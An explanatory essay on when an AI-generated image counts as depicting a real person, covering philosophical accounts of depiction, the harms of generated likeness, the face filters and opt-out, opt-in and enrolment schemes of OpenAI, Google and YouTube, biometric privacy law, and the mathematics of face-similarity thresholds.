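# When a generated image counts as a real person: similarity filters, lookalikes and the law of likeness

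## Three ways an image can be "of" someone

An image generator makes pictures from a written request, called a prompt, and sometimes also from reference pictures the user supplies. Many companies that run image generators forbid pictures of real people who have not given permission. To enforce the rule, they need a way to tell when a generated picture is of a real person, which is difficult even in a simple case. Suppose a user asks for "a man of about fifty in a dinner jacket, standing at a bar", without naming anyone or having anyone in mind, and the face in the picture looks very much like a well-known film star's.

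Nobody asked for a picture of the star, so on one view this isn't one, but on another view it is, because people who see it will think it is him.

Something close to this happens in practice. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) describes a test of fourteen generators on subjects including the actor Daniel Craig. Some prompts named him, and others only described a tall, lean actor with short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw. In 56 attempts, the generators refused 7 times and produced his likeness 19 times. These totals combine both kinds of prompt, so they do not show how often a description alone produced his likeness. The testers also had Craig in mind when they wrote the description, whereas the user at the bar was not thinking of anyone.

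### Generators and filters

*Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) explains how a generator learns to reproduce a face. Engineers train it on a very large set of labelled pictures, from which it learns which arrangements of pixels go with which words. If the pictures show many different people, the faces it makes tend to be average or indistinct blends. If enough of them show one person, it can make new pictures of that person in settings where nobody photographed them. Public figures are the most exposed because public datasets contain so many labelled photographs of them. But a user can also produce a private person's likeness, either by training an existing generator further on a few photographs or by editing a photograph directly. Bariach and colleagues also consider a case in which the one-word prompt "person" returns a defamatory picture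 of somebody famous.

The company can step in at two points. A prompt filter refuses a request that contains, for example, a celebrity's name. An output filter checks the finished picture before the user receives it. Only an output filter can help with the man in the dinner jacket, since the prompt contains nothing to object to. A typical output filter compares the face in the picture with the faces on a protected list of real people whose likeness the company wants to block. A face-recognition model gives each comparison a similarity score for how alike the two faces are, and the filter blocks the picture if any score is above a chosen threshold.

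Such a filter can block a picture that the rule allows (a false positive) or let through one that the rule forbids (a false negative). Lowering the threshold produces fewer false negatives but more false positives.

Both definitions mention the rule, so nobody can count a filter's errors until someone has said what "of" means. If the rule forbids pictures made from the star, blocking the picture of the man at the bar is a false positive, because nothing of the star's went into it. If the rule forbids pictures that people will take for the star, blocking the same picture at the same score is correct.

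### Derivation, resemblance and recognisability

"Depicts a real person" can mean at least three relations. One is derivation, a causal link from a real person's name, images or voice to the output. The philosopher David Kaplan gave an account of this relation for ordinary pictures in *Quantifying In* (1968). He held that a picture is of a person if that person played a significant part in the chain of causes that produced it and was also its object. (Without the condition about the object, every painting would be of its painter.) On this account, resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient. A police artist's sketch from witnesses' descriptions is of the criminal, even if it looks nothing like him. But if an artist combines facial features according to how common each one is, the sketch is of nobody, even though the artist can rightly expect it to look like someone. The person it happens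 to look like had no special part in its making.

A generator asked for an unnamed man works much like the artist who draws from statistics. But the star's photographs were probably among the millions in the training data, and if there were enough of them, he may have had a special part after all. Reproducing the identity of someone in the data used to train or steer a generator is usually called identity leakage. The user can't tell whether it has happened from the picture or from what they intended. The police sketch raises a different difficulty, because by Kaplan's reasoning a prompt that describes Craig in detail yields a picture of Craig, even though it contains neither his name nor his photograph.

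Resemblance is measurable likeness, and it is the only one of these relations that a similarity score captures directly. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that no amount of resemblance is enough to make one thing a picture of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) sets out his reasons. The star resembles his portrait as much as it resembles him, but he is not a picture of it. Two copies of the portrait also resemble each other more than either resembles the star, though neither is a picture of the other. Other philosophers reply that Goodman was attacking a cruder view than anyone held. John Hyman, for instance, gives resemblance a large role in explaining how a picture presents its subject, but holds that whom it portrays depends mostly on the artist's intention.

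That reply does not help a filter, which uses only a score and has no access to anyone's intention. Knowing the intention would not settle much here either, because the user wanted what philosophers call a genre picture, which shows a kind of thing, such as a man at a bar, but no particular man.

A similarity score can mislead. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of six systems that generate synthetic faces. Using a similarity threshold, the researchers could match synthetic faces to real faces in the training data of every dataset they examined. But when people reviewed the matches, they found that some contained no visible face, and they disagreed that the faces in others were similar. The researchers concluded that passing a threshold is not enough to prove leakage.

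Recognisability is whether viewers can tell which real person an output shows. Bariach and colleagues reviewed a series of legal disputes and found no objective trait that makes a picture someone's likeness, so they based their definition on recognisability. They count a picture as a likeness if it identifies a person well enough to leave viewers unsure whether it represents them. Whether a picture is a likeness therefore depends on who is looking. Millions can recognise a film star, but a particular schoolteacher might be recognisable only to the few hundred people she knows. Viewers may also recognise someone by something other than the face, such as a tattoo. Mai and colleagues cite a study in which human judgements of identity diverged from computed similarity, although its test images came from older techniques than today's generators.

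The following cases are invented, and show how the relations come apart.

| Case | Example | Derivation | Resemblance | Recognisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance double | A prompt for "a baker at dawn" gives a face like a television actor's, though the training data held no picture of him | None | High | High, among people who know the actor |
| Disguised copy | A games studio starts from a stranger's holiday photograph and reworks the face for its heroine | Yes | Low | Low |
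| Caricature | A prompt names a government minister, and the generator draws a cartoon that is mostly eyebrows | Yes | Low | High |
| Hired impersonator | An advertiser generates pictures from photographs of a singer's professional double, who has agreed to it | From the double, not from the singer | High | High, as the singer |
| Costume on a robot | A faceless robot wears a famous conjuror's cape and monocle on a copy of his stage | Not from his face or voice | No face to score | Viewers think of him, but do not take the robot for him |

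The robot is an example of evocation, which means bringing a person to mind through voice, costume, setting or props without reproducing their face. A filter that only compares faces would block the baker and probably the singer's double, and would allow the other three pictures. Those results would be correct only under a rule about resemblance, not one about either of the other two relations.

In practice, it can be hard to tell which of the three cases applies. In July 2026 an advertising actress in Beijing, Ms Feng, came across an AI-made drama series whose heroine seemed to have her mouth, nose, ears and face shape. In one shot, she said, strands of hair fell at exactly the same angle as in portraits she had posted two years earlier. According to 华龙网's *北漂女演员身陷AI融脸"罗生门"* (2026), a report on a Chongqing news site, the production company denied using her pictures and refused to show her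 the original generation instructions. One of its employees was among Feng's online contacts, but the woman who generated the character said that she worked in another department and had never seen Feng's photographs. The company has since given the heroine a new face and sued Feng for damaging its reputation. Commenters online argued about whether the two faces were alike, but agreement on that would not have settled whether the heroine's face was derived from Feng's pictures.

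### Which harm goes with which relation

Bariach and colleagues sort the harms of generated likeness into seven groups, including damaged reputations, extortion and misinformation. Four complaints matter most for a rule about likeness, and they do not all depend on the same relation between the image and the person.

Deception depends on recognisability. A realistic picture of a politician under arrest misleads only people who recognise the politician, and it misleads them just as much if the likeness arose by chance. The politician may then have to publicly deny something that never happened, which Bariach and colleagues count as a separate harm. Realism matters too, because most people will recognise a minister in a cartoon but hardly anyone will be fooled.

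Sexual humiliation also depends mainly on the person being recognisable, though often only to a small circle. Mai and colleagues report that websites that let users "nudify" pictures of real people receive over 40 million unique visitors a month. The laws they examine, those of England and Wales and of the United States, cover an intimate picture of an adult only if the person is real and identifiable, and the official guidance does not specify how similar the picture has to be. A coincidental resemblance can also do damage. Feng asked how a person in her position could explain that the character was not her if somebody reworked the face into something worse.

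A person can lose income in two ways. An advertiser who uses a star's face, or that of a convincing double, gets the benefit of an endorsement without paying for it, but only if the public recognises the star. A narrator whose voice a company has cloned can lose work to the clone even if no listener could name her, and in her case it matters only that the clone was derived from her voice. Voice actors have resisted the unlimited use of their voices for this reason, as *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) notes.

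Loss of control requires only that the image be derived from the person. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, considers a pornographic fake that its maker can never share and its subject can never discover. It deceives nobody and costs nobody any money. Kirkpatrick holds that it still wrongs the subject, because the maker has used her face as raw material without her authority, and compares it to forging someone's signature on a cheque for a sum they really owe. A watermark would not put this right, just as admitting to a forgery does not make it acceptable. Kirkpatrick concedes that some readers will not share the intuition. Bariach and colleagues locate most harms in distribution, reasoning that the person who generated a picture knows it is artificial, but they make an exception for sexual images.

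Kirkpatrick separates depiction from simulation because the argument has to leave room for portraits and satire. A painter or cartoonist interprets the subject through their own skill, while a deepfake processes the subject's biometric data. This distinction works well for hand-drawn cartoons but less well for the minister in the table, whose cartoon came from a generator trained on photographs of real people. If the processing is what wrongs the subject, the generated cartoon seems to wrong him while an identical one drawn in ink would not, which is hard to accept.

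Two faces can score very high for similarity without anyone being injured, unless viewers recognise someone or someone's pictures were used to make the image. Filters measure resemblance because software can measure it, and the result is useful as evidence of the other two relations.

Existing legal rights offer partial protection. The right of publicity, which about half of US states recognise, is a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity, so it does not cover most non-commercial abuse. Many other countries recognise a right to one's own portrait. This is a personality right, which grew out of privacy and applies even if the face has no market value. The United Kingdom has no general right of this kind. In November 2026, Judi Dench, Ian McKellen and other actors signed an open letter asking the government for one, according to Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett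 among actors urging UK government* (2026). The actors' union Equity, which organised the letter, wants the protection to extend to everyone, according to The News International's *Why are British actors angry over AI companies?* (2026).

A company that wants a single rule against all four harms will need more than one test. For deception and humiliation, it has to ask what viewers would think. For a cloned voice or a secretly used photograph, it has to ask how the output was made, which it cannot learn from viewers. Sexual images of children need no identity test where the law covers wholly synthetic ones.

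Treating the answer to one question as the answer to another leads to mistakes. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026) reports an example from automated systems that had to decide whether a use of someone's likeness was authorised. When no licence existed, several of them took the label "AI-generated" as evidence that the picture involved no real person. A statement that the requester owned the image file made the mistake worse. The paper's remedy is to establish whose likeness a picture carries before considering where the picture came from.

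## How filters in use decide, and whom they protect

A company can check the prompt, any picture the user uploads for the generator to work from, and the finished picture. OpenAI and Google check all three. Both publish much less about how they judge each one, or about which people the checks cover.

### Prompts, uploads and finished pictures

The simplest check is a blocklist, a list of names that the company will not accept in a prompt. OpenAI had one for DALL·E 3, the image generator it added to ChatGPT in 2023. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT could also refuse a request, and it removed the names of public figures from the prompts it accepted. In one test prompt, for an image of Kim Jong-un playing a ukulele on a beach in Hawaii, ChatGPT replaced his name with "a political leader" and kept the beach and the ukulele.

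Rewriting a prompt at least gives the user a picture, but the picture may show a real person. The early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures whom nobody had named, so a general request for a famous pop star could produce a real one. Name checks can also block too much, because many private people share a name with somebody famous.

A name check does not screen uploaded photographs. For those, a company can check whether the picture shows a real person and who that person is. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator added to ChatGPT in March 2025, describes a classifier (a model that sorts its inputs into categories) that makes only the first check. It labels each upload as containing a photorealistic adult, a photorealistic child or no photorealistic person. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it found 99% of those that contained a photorealistic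 person, and about one in ten of the images it flagged contained no such person.

Age was harder to classify. A fifth of the pictures that the classifier labelled as children did not show children, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. At launch, users could not edit uploaded photographs of children, so the filter might have wrongly stopped a young-looking adult from editing a picture of themselves, even though it did not identify anyone.

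The last check is on the finished picture. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI used a classifier that detected and removed images of public figures, but did not say whether the classifier compared faces with a list or what score counted as a match. OpenAI's later generators use what it calls a safety reasoning monitor, a model that takes in text and images and is trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies. In principle, this monitor can consider what the user asked for, which a comparison of two faces can't. But OpenAI has not published a list or a threshold for it, so outsiders cannot work out which faces it would treat as a real person's.

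### What OpenAI measured in 2023

DALL·E 3 is now old, but its system card describes an unusually detailed test of a filter for public figures. Before release, OpenAI gave an early version to a small group of users and analysed more than 100,000 of their requests. About 3,500 of the resulting images contained public figures. OpenAI puts this at less than 2.6% of the images, which implies a total of at least about 135,000. It then added ChatGPT's refusals, a longer blocklist and the output classifier, and tested the result in two ways.

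For the first test, OpenAI used the language model GPT-4 to write 500 prompts asking for public figures. It then used a classifier to find the images that contained faces and GPT-4 to identify whose they were, and people reviewed the labels. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from the early version and in none from the release version.

The starting rate is surprisingly low for prompts that all asked for somebody famous. The early version was probably already removing most of the names, which would have left little for the new measures to catch. Finding none in 500 also doesn't prove that the rate fell to zero. If each prompt produced one image, a filter that let through 0.6% would still produce none about one time in twenty. And GPT-4 could only label people it recognised, so it might have missed someone less famous, such as a provincial mayor.

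The second test used 500 prompts from the early users, which OpenAI had already found likely to produce public figures. With the release version, about 0.7% of these prompts produced images of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, and the image component, which included the output classifier, refused 29.0%. The remaining 36.5% produced images without a public figure.

The refusals add up to 62.8%, or about 314 prompts, and the card does not show how many of them were justified. These prompts came from ordinary use and asked for public figures less openly than the synthetic ones. If the image component blocked a picture of an invented man who happened to look like a senator, the 29.0% includes that refusal along with those that blocked pictures of the senator himself.

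OpenAI published no false-positive rate for the public-figure filter, but in the same card it reported that its classifier for sexual images wrongly flagged 22.3% of the harmless images in one test set at first, and 10.4% after further work. A similar test for public figures would need many pictures of people who aren't public figures, including lookalikes, and someone would have to decide whether the filter should flag each lookalike.

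### From blocking to opting out

Google still blocks images of famous people by default in the generators it sells to developers through its cloud service, Vertex AI. When a filter blocks something, the developer may receive a numerical code, which Google Cloud explains in a published table. In the "Celebrity" category, 29310472 refers to the prompt and 15236754 to the output image. Another code, 64151117, covers a celebrity or a child, so a developer who receives it can't tell which of the two triggered the filter. All three codes concern photorealistic pictures, so cartoons may be allowed.

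For the video generator Veo, Google Cloud uses the term "prominent person" and mentions an allowlist of projects, which suggests that it lifts the restriction for some customers. Its sample error message attaches one of the celebrity codes to a picture the user had uploaded. Google does not define "celebrity" or "prominent person" on either page, or say how alike two faces have to be. It also does not say how many people the filter covers, which matters because a longer list means more chance matches.

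OpenAI had tried to prevent DALL·E from generating any image of a public figure. In March 2025, it began allowing images of adult public figures with the GPT-4o generator, but let public figures opt out and kept its restrictions on content such as sexual and violent images. It hoped this would support educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gave a further reason that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She wrote that the company did not want to be the judge of who was "important enough" to protect, and that anyone the models could depict would be able to decide for themselves.

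This is a fair objection to a list of celebrities, which somebody at the company has to draw up, but an opt-out solves less than it seems to. The official document offers it to public figures, while Jang offered it to anyone the models can depict, which means everyone once users can upload photographs. An opt-out also puts the work on the person depicted, who has to learn that the generator can produce their face and then find out how to object. A well-known actor has an agent to do this, but a less famous person, such as a weather presenter, probably does not.

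The 2025 document also reports how often the system wrongly refused acceptable requests, though only for all policies together. On prompts from outside testers who were trying to provoke failures, the checks on prompts and outputs wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. Adding refusals by the chat model raised this to 14.4%, while the share of results that broke no rule rose only from 95.5% to 97.1%. On prompts meant to reflect everyday use, the full system wrongly refused 0.7%. The difference shows how much a false-positive rate depends on the requests in the test. A likeness filter, for example, could wrongly refuse very few requests for landscapes but many more for portraits.

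### Sora's opt-in rule

OpenAI set stricter rules for Sora 2, a video generator it released in September 2025 with a social media app. Users could record their own likeness for a feature called cameo and decide how others could use it. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company blocked text prompts for public figures and videos of any other real people who had not consented through cameo.

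A list of people who have consented isn't enough to enforce an opt-in rule, because a filter using it can't tell an unlisted real person from an invented one. If it blocked every unlisted face, Sora could not have made a film with fictional characters. OpenAI therefore also restricted uploads. At launch, it limited pictures containing photorealistic people and accepted no videos. Such measures enforce the rule by keeping users from deriving a likeness from someone's picture or video, and they protect private people as well as celebrities. They do not prevent chance resemblance or identity leakage.

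The launch rules did not prevent videos of the dead. Users made clips of Martin Luther King Jr. that OpenAI called disrespectful, and the company temporarily blocked his likeness, according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*. In a joint statement with King's estate, OpenAI said there were free speech interests in depicting historical figures but that families should ultimately have control (Fortune, 2025). Living people had to opt in before their likenesses could be used, but a dead person's likeness could be used unless their representatives asked OpenAI not to.

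Living performers also complained, led by the actor Bryan Cranston. In October 2025, Biometric Update reported a joint statement in which OpenAI promised to better protect the voices and likenesses of people who had not opted in.

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing the Sora app (AP, 2026). A spokesperson told Engadget that the company was also withdrawing Sora from its service for developers (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*). OpenAI cited growing demand for computing power and a turn towards robotics research, and did not blame the likeness rules. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reported that the company had also dropped its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT. Sora's early closure therefore tells us little about whether an opt-in rule can work.

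### The system cards of 2026

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, shows how much the checks on prompts and images each contribute. OpenAI ran prompts designed to break its rules and obtained 3,112 images, of which 685 broke them. The image check caught 598 of these (87.3%), and the prompt check would have caught 529 (77.2%). Together they caught 658 (96.1%), including 129 that only the image check caught and 60 that only the prompt check caught. The figures cover every policy, including violence and sexual content, and OpenAI gives none for likeness alone.

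The same card reports that 99.1% of the images had a "safe output". That measure counts both the images that broke no rule and those that the filters caught, so a filter that blocked every image would score 100%.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) breaks its results down by policy but has no category for likeness. It puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", along with religious satire and attempts to defeat the safeguards. For prompts in this category, the system showed the user a forbidden picture 1.64% of the time with one of the two new models and 1.53% with the other. Neither of the 2026 cards reports how often the system blocked acceptable pictures, though OpenAI measured this across all policies in 2025.

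In 2023, DALL·E 3's filter was meant to catch any picture of a public figure. The category in the newer tests includes a picture of a real person only if it is fabricated in a harmful way or compromises them, so a monitor has to judge whether the picture harms or compromises the person as well as who it shows.

### The famous, the enrolled and everyone else

These rules differ in whom they protect and in how much they ask of that person.

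| Rule | Example | What the person has to do | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block famous people | Google's celebrity filter | Nothing | Anyone the company does not count as famous |
| Block people who object | OpenAI's opt-out from 2025 | Find out about it and ask | Anyone who does not ask |
| Search for people who enrol | YouTube's likeness detection | Prove their identity and review matches | Children, and adults who have not enrolled |
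| Block everyone who has not consented | Sora 2, for living people | Nothing, unless they want to appear | In principle nobody, but users lose many legitimate pictures |

YouTube explains its system more fully than the other companies do. An adult who enrols must supply a government-issued identity document and a short selfie video. YouTube uses that video and pictures of the person from their own channel to compute a likeness template, a mathematical description of the face. It then scans each new video upload once for faces that match an enrolled template, whichever generator the uploader used.

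A match does not remove a video automatically. The enrolled person reviews the video and can request its removal on privacy grounds, file a copyright complaint if it reuses their own footage, or leave it up. YouTube decides whether to grant a removal request, considering factors such as whether the video is parody or satire. The enrolled person's review handles mistaken identity well, since people can usually tell whether a face is theirs. Review is also necessary because the system flags genuine footage of enrolled people, and a face template can't show whether a video is fake.

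According to Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, YouTube opened the tool to creators in its Partner Program in October 2025, to a pilot group of politicians, officials and journalists in March 2026, and to all creators over 18 in May. YouTube still labels the tool experimental, and it is not available in some countries. Only someone who owns or manages a channel can set it up, and it does not search older videos.

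The consequences of a match have become more serious since August 2026, when people and their representatives became able to file likeness claims, which can block a video completely. PPC Land (2026) lists four grounds on which an uploader can dispute a claim: the person consented, the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, the footage is genuine, or the person doesn't appear in it. An uploader would use the last ground to contest a false match. These disputes could provide a real measure of false matches, but YouTube has not published how many succeed.

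In September, YouTube also added voice to its face-matching system to make matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). On December 4, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) announced a tool that searches for AI imitations of a singer's voice, again only for artists who take part. These artists can ask YouTube to remove a match or leave it up. They can't yet earn money from it (Flynn, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*), although copyright owners can do so through YouTube's older system for matching recordings.

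### What it costs to store a face

To search for a person's face, YouTube has to keep a description of it, called a template. It stores the template, the selfie video and the person's full legal name for up to three years after they last sign in, and deletes them if the person turns the feature off. It does not use the data to train Google's generative models without consent. A leak is still a greater risk than with most personal data, because people can't change their face the way they can change a password.

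The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is one of two laws that are especially strict about biometric data. It puts this data in the same special category as health data when somebody processes it to identify a person uniquely. Article 9 forbids such processing unless an exception applies, and the obvious exception for an enrolment service is explicit consent. The ban covers computing a template from a photograph to recognise the person in it, but an ordinary photograph isn't covered merely because it shows a face.

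Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires a private company to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. The company must destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with it, whichever comes first. People can sue over violations, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally.

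Enrolment fits these laws fairly well, since the person being searched for has agreed to it. YouTube asks for consent before it makes a template, and its three-year limit resembles the one in Illinois. The difficulty is that, to find an enrolled face, the software must also scan the other faces in the videos, including children's. YouTube says it discards those scans immediately and can't use them to identify anyone who has not enrolled. For these scans, it relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis in the GDPR that does not require consent.

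Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests, so the argument depends on whether scanning a bystander counts as processing biometric data to identify them. YouTube can argue that the scan never yields a name, though a critic can reply that the software has to measure a bystander's face and compare it with the templates before it can rule them out. The critic has a point, but if YouTube really does discard the scan at once, the harm is small, and certainly smaller than that of keeping a permanent template.

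Celebrities on a protected list have usually not enrolled, so a company that computes and stores their templates to protect them does so without the consent that both laws normally require. When someone opts out, the company can block prompts that mention them using only their name, but it needs a template to catch unnamed likenesses by matching faces. A person who objects to an AI company handling their face would then have to let it keep a description of that face.

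Protecting everyone by face matching would require a face template for every person. Few people would accept being in such a database without their consent, and OpenAI's own *Usage policies* (October 2025 version) forbid customers to use its services for face-recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. Restrictions on uploads protect private people and intrude much less on privacy, since the software only has to detect that a realistic face is present.

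### Two complaints from users

Little data on wrongful blocks is public, so complaints on Google's developer forum are of some interest. The two that follow are each one user's account and don't show how often wrongful blocks happen.

The first user wanted consistent pictures of characters for stories. In *My AI-generated image looks like Jennifer Lawrence?*, the user describes giving Google's system a photograph of a friend, taken from behind, and asking it to turn her round and create a face. The new face resembled the actress Jennifer Lawrence, and for a while the system refused to edit the picture further. The user concluded that a filter had misidentified the invented woman as Lawrence, and someone who replied on the forum agreed. This is plausible, but the error messages had vague labels such as "Other" and "Safety", so the user was inferring the cause.

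If the inference is right, the complaint is hard to dismiss, because Google's filter rejected a face that Google's own generator had made. The user also argued that the system should have used its own watermark to tell that the picture was not a real photograph of Lawrence. That argument is weaker, because a deepfake of Lawrence made with the same generator would carry the same mark. To clear the picture, Google would need to know whether the face came from photographs of her, and the user had no way of showing that it didn't.

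In the second case, the filter may have identified the person correctly. *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a post by Xerost, describes a planned commercial service that would make short videos of a celebrity artist, alone or with a fan. According to the post, the artist and their agency had signed a licence that covered AI-generated video. Google's system still rejected the artist's photograph at upload, with a message about "certain prominent individuals". The developer asked whether Google had any process for checking a licence. The reply suggested contacting a sales representative or trying another forum.

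A more accurate face-recognition model would not help this developer, because the problem is that there is no record of permission. Google's allowlist for Veo may be meant for such customers, though the reply did not mention it. Sora's cameo feature recorded consent before anyone made a video, and YouTube lets an uploader show consent afterwards in a dispute. Without a step like these, a filter treats a licensed picture the same as a forged one.

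## How a face becomes a score, and a score a verdict

OpenAI and Google have not published how their filters compare faces, but most modern face-recognition systems work in much the same way. The software finds the face in a picture, straightens it, converts it into a list of numbers and compares that list with the list for another face to produce a similarity score.

### From a picture to a list of numbers

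A detector first searches the picture for faces and marks a few landmarks on each, typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that these landmarks fall in standard positions. Cropping removes the film star's dinner jacket and the bar behind him, so neither can affect the score. The crop is often tiny. Most of the public collections of synthetic faces reviewed in *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) contain images of only 112 by 112 pixels. If the detector finds no face, as with the conjuror's robot, the software has nothing to compare.

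A neural network then converts the crop into an embedding, a fixed-length list of usually a few hundred numbers. Together the numbers act as coordinates that give a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions. No single number measures anything as simple as the width of the nose. The network is trained to give photographs of the same person nearly the same direction.

Most systems compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between their directions. For embeddings a and b, each with n numbers, the formula is:

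cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The score is 1 if the two directions are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

If embeddings had only three numbers, the filter's reference photograph of the film star might have the embedding (2, 1, 2). Its length is the square root of 4 + 1 + 4, which is 3. Another photograph of him has the embedding (2, 2, 1), which also has length 3. Multiplying the two embeddings' numbers in pairs and adding the results gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Dividing by the product of the lengths, 9, gives a score of about 0.89. The generated man at the bar has the embedding (−1, 2, 2), also of length 3, so his score against the reference photograph is (−2 + 2 + 4)/9, or about 0.44. A filter with a threshold of 0.4 would block him and one with a threshold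 of 0.5 would let him through, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either threshold.

### How the network learns

Two older methods show where the directions come from. Google researchers published FaceNet in 2015. They trained it on sets of three photographs: an anchor (A), a second photograph of the same person (P) and a photograph of somebody else (N). Training adjusted the network until the anchor was closer to P than to N by at least a fixed margin m:

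distance(A, P)² + m < distance(A, N)²

This takes a great many photographs. FaceNet's private training set had about 200 million images of 8 million people, according to Borsukiewicz and colleagues.

ArcFace, which a group led by Jiankang Deng presented in 2019, does not use the sets of three. It gives each person in the training data a central direction, which the network learns along with the embeddings. Each photograph should lie at a smaller angle to its own person's centre than to anyone else's. ArcFace adds about 29 degrees to the angle from the person's own centre before comparing. Suppose a photograph lies 40 degrees from its own person's centre and 60 degrees from the nearest stranger's. It would normally pass, but ArcFace treats the 40 degrees as 69, so the photograph counts as too close to the stranger and training continues. This training produces a tight cluster for each person,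 with gaps between the clusters.

Both methods train a network to place photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. The trained network can then embed people who were not in its training data, so a company can add someone to a protected list without retraining the network.

Neither method defines resemblance. The network trains on photographs labeled with who is in them, and it learns whatever features tell those people apart. These may not be the features that people notice, so two faces that viewers find strikingly alike can still get a low score.

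### Two kinds of error

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a large, ongoing evaluation of face-recognition algorithms. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains how to measure the two basic errors. The false match rate is the fraction of photo pairs showing different people that score at or above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the fraction of pairs showing the same person that score below it.

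The two sets of scores can be pictured as two hills on a line from −1 to 1. Scores for different people form a hill around 0, with a thin slope to the right for strangers who happen to look alike. Scores for the same person form a hill further right. This hill is usually wider, because two photographs of one person may differ in lighting, expression or age, and its left slope overlaps the first hill. The threshold is a vertical line through the overlap. The share of the left hill to the right of the line is the false match rate, and the share of the right hill to the left of the line is the false non-match rate. Moving the line reduces one error and increases the other, so reducing both requires a better algorithm or better pictures.

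Better pictures mostly reduce false non-matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that these errors depend strongly on image quality and are more common when the lighting is bad or the camera is badly aimed. False matches occur even in pristine images, mainly because two faces are anatomically similar. Image generators tend to produce sharp, well-lit faces, so we can't expect better pictures to eliminate a filter's false matches.

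"False match" is also a narrower term than "false positive". If Google's filter correctly recognised the licensed artist, its block was a false positive but would not count towards a false match rate.

### Setting the threshold

An operator usually starts by choosing a false match rate it can tolerate. It collects pairs of photographs of different people, scores each pair and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. With 10,000 pairs and a tolerated rate of 0.1%, the threshold goes at the tenth-highest score. The operator needs pairs of photographs of the same person only afterwards, to find out how many true matches it will miss. The tolerable rate depends on what happens after a match, and NIST mentions that some operators choose it to limit how many cases go to human reviewers.

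Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues set thresholds this way for five recognition models in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026). They chose a rate of 0.1%, following guidance for automated border control from Frontex, the European Union's border agency. Their pairs of different people came from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a widely used public collection of photographs. The threshold for EdgeFace, a compact model designed for devices such as phones, was 0.2316.

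A score of 0.23 is unusually high for two directions chosen at random, even though the scale ends at 1, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions such directions are almost always very close to perpendicular. The score corresponds to an angle of about 77 degrees, so EdgeFace can treat two faces as the same person when their directions are not far from a right angle.

NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, so the score does not mean there is a 23% chance of a match. It also warns that developers choose their own scales. Some use 0 to 1, others 0 to 100 or even 300 to 10,000. A threshold therefore applies to one algorithm, and often to only one version of it. If Google announced that its celebrity filter used a threshold of 0.6, outsiders would learn almost nothing. The false match rate would be much more informative, provided Google also said what kinds of pairs it had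 used to measure that rate.

The threshold depends heavily on the choice of pairs. The standard LFW test has 3,000 pairs of different people, so at a rate of 0.1% the threshold depends on the three highest-scoring pairs. Borsukiewicz and colleagues noted in 2025 that LFW also contains some mislabelled images. If LFW listed one person under two names, two photographs of that person could be treated as a pair of different people, score among the top three and raise the threshold.

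LFW also pairs strangers at random, so many pairs consist of a man and a woman or a young person and an old one. NIST recommends comparing people of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity, who are harder to tell apart. A threshold that produces 0.1% false matches on random pairs will produce more on pairs of lean, dark-haired men in their forties. A filter makes a similar comparison when a prompt describes someone like Daniel Craig.

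### What the latest tests found

Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarises NIST's results as of October 19, 2026, when NIST listed one algorithm from each of 451 developers. Neurotechnology is one of these developers, though its algorithm was behind the best in all six tests. Each test fixes the false match rate and measures how many true matches the algorithms missed.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best false non-match rate | Median false non-match rate |
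|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots taken at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with the head turned at least 45 degrees further in one | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photograph and kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

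The leading algorithm missed only about one in 700 true matches between visa and border photographs, at a false match rate one-thousandth of the rate used for EdgeFace. For pictures like these, the scores for same-person and different-person pairs hardly overlap.

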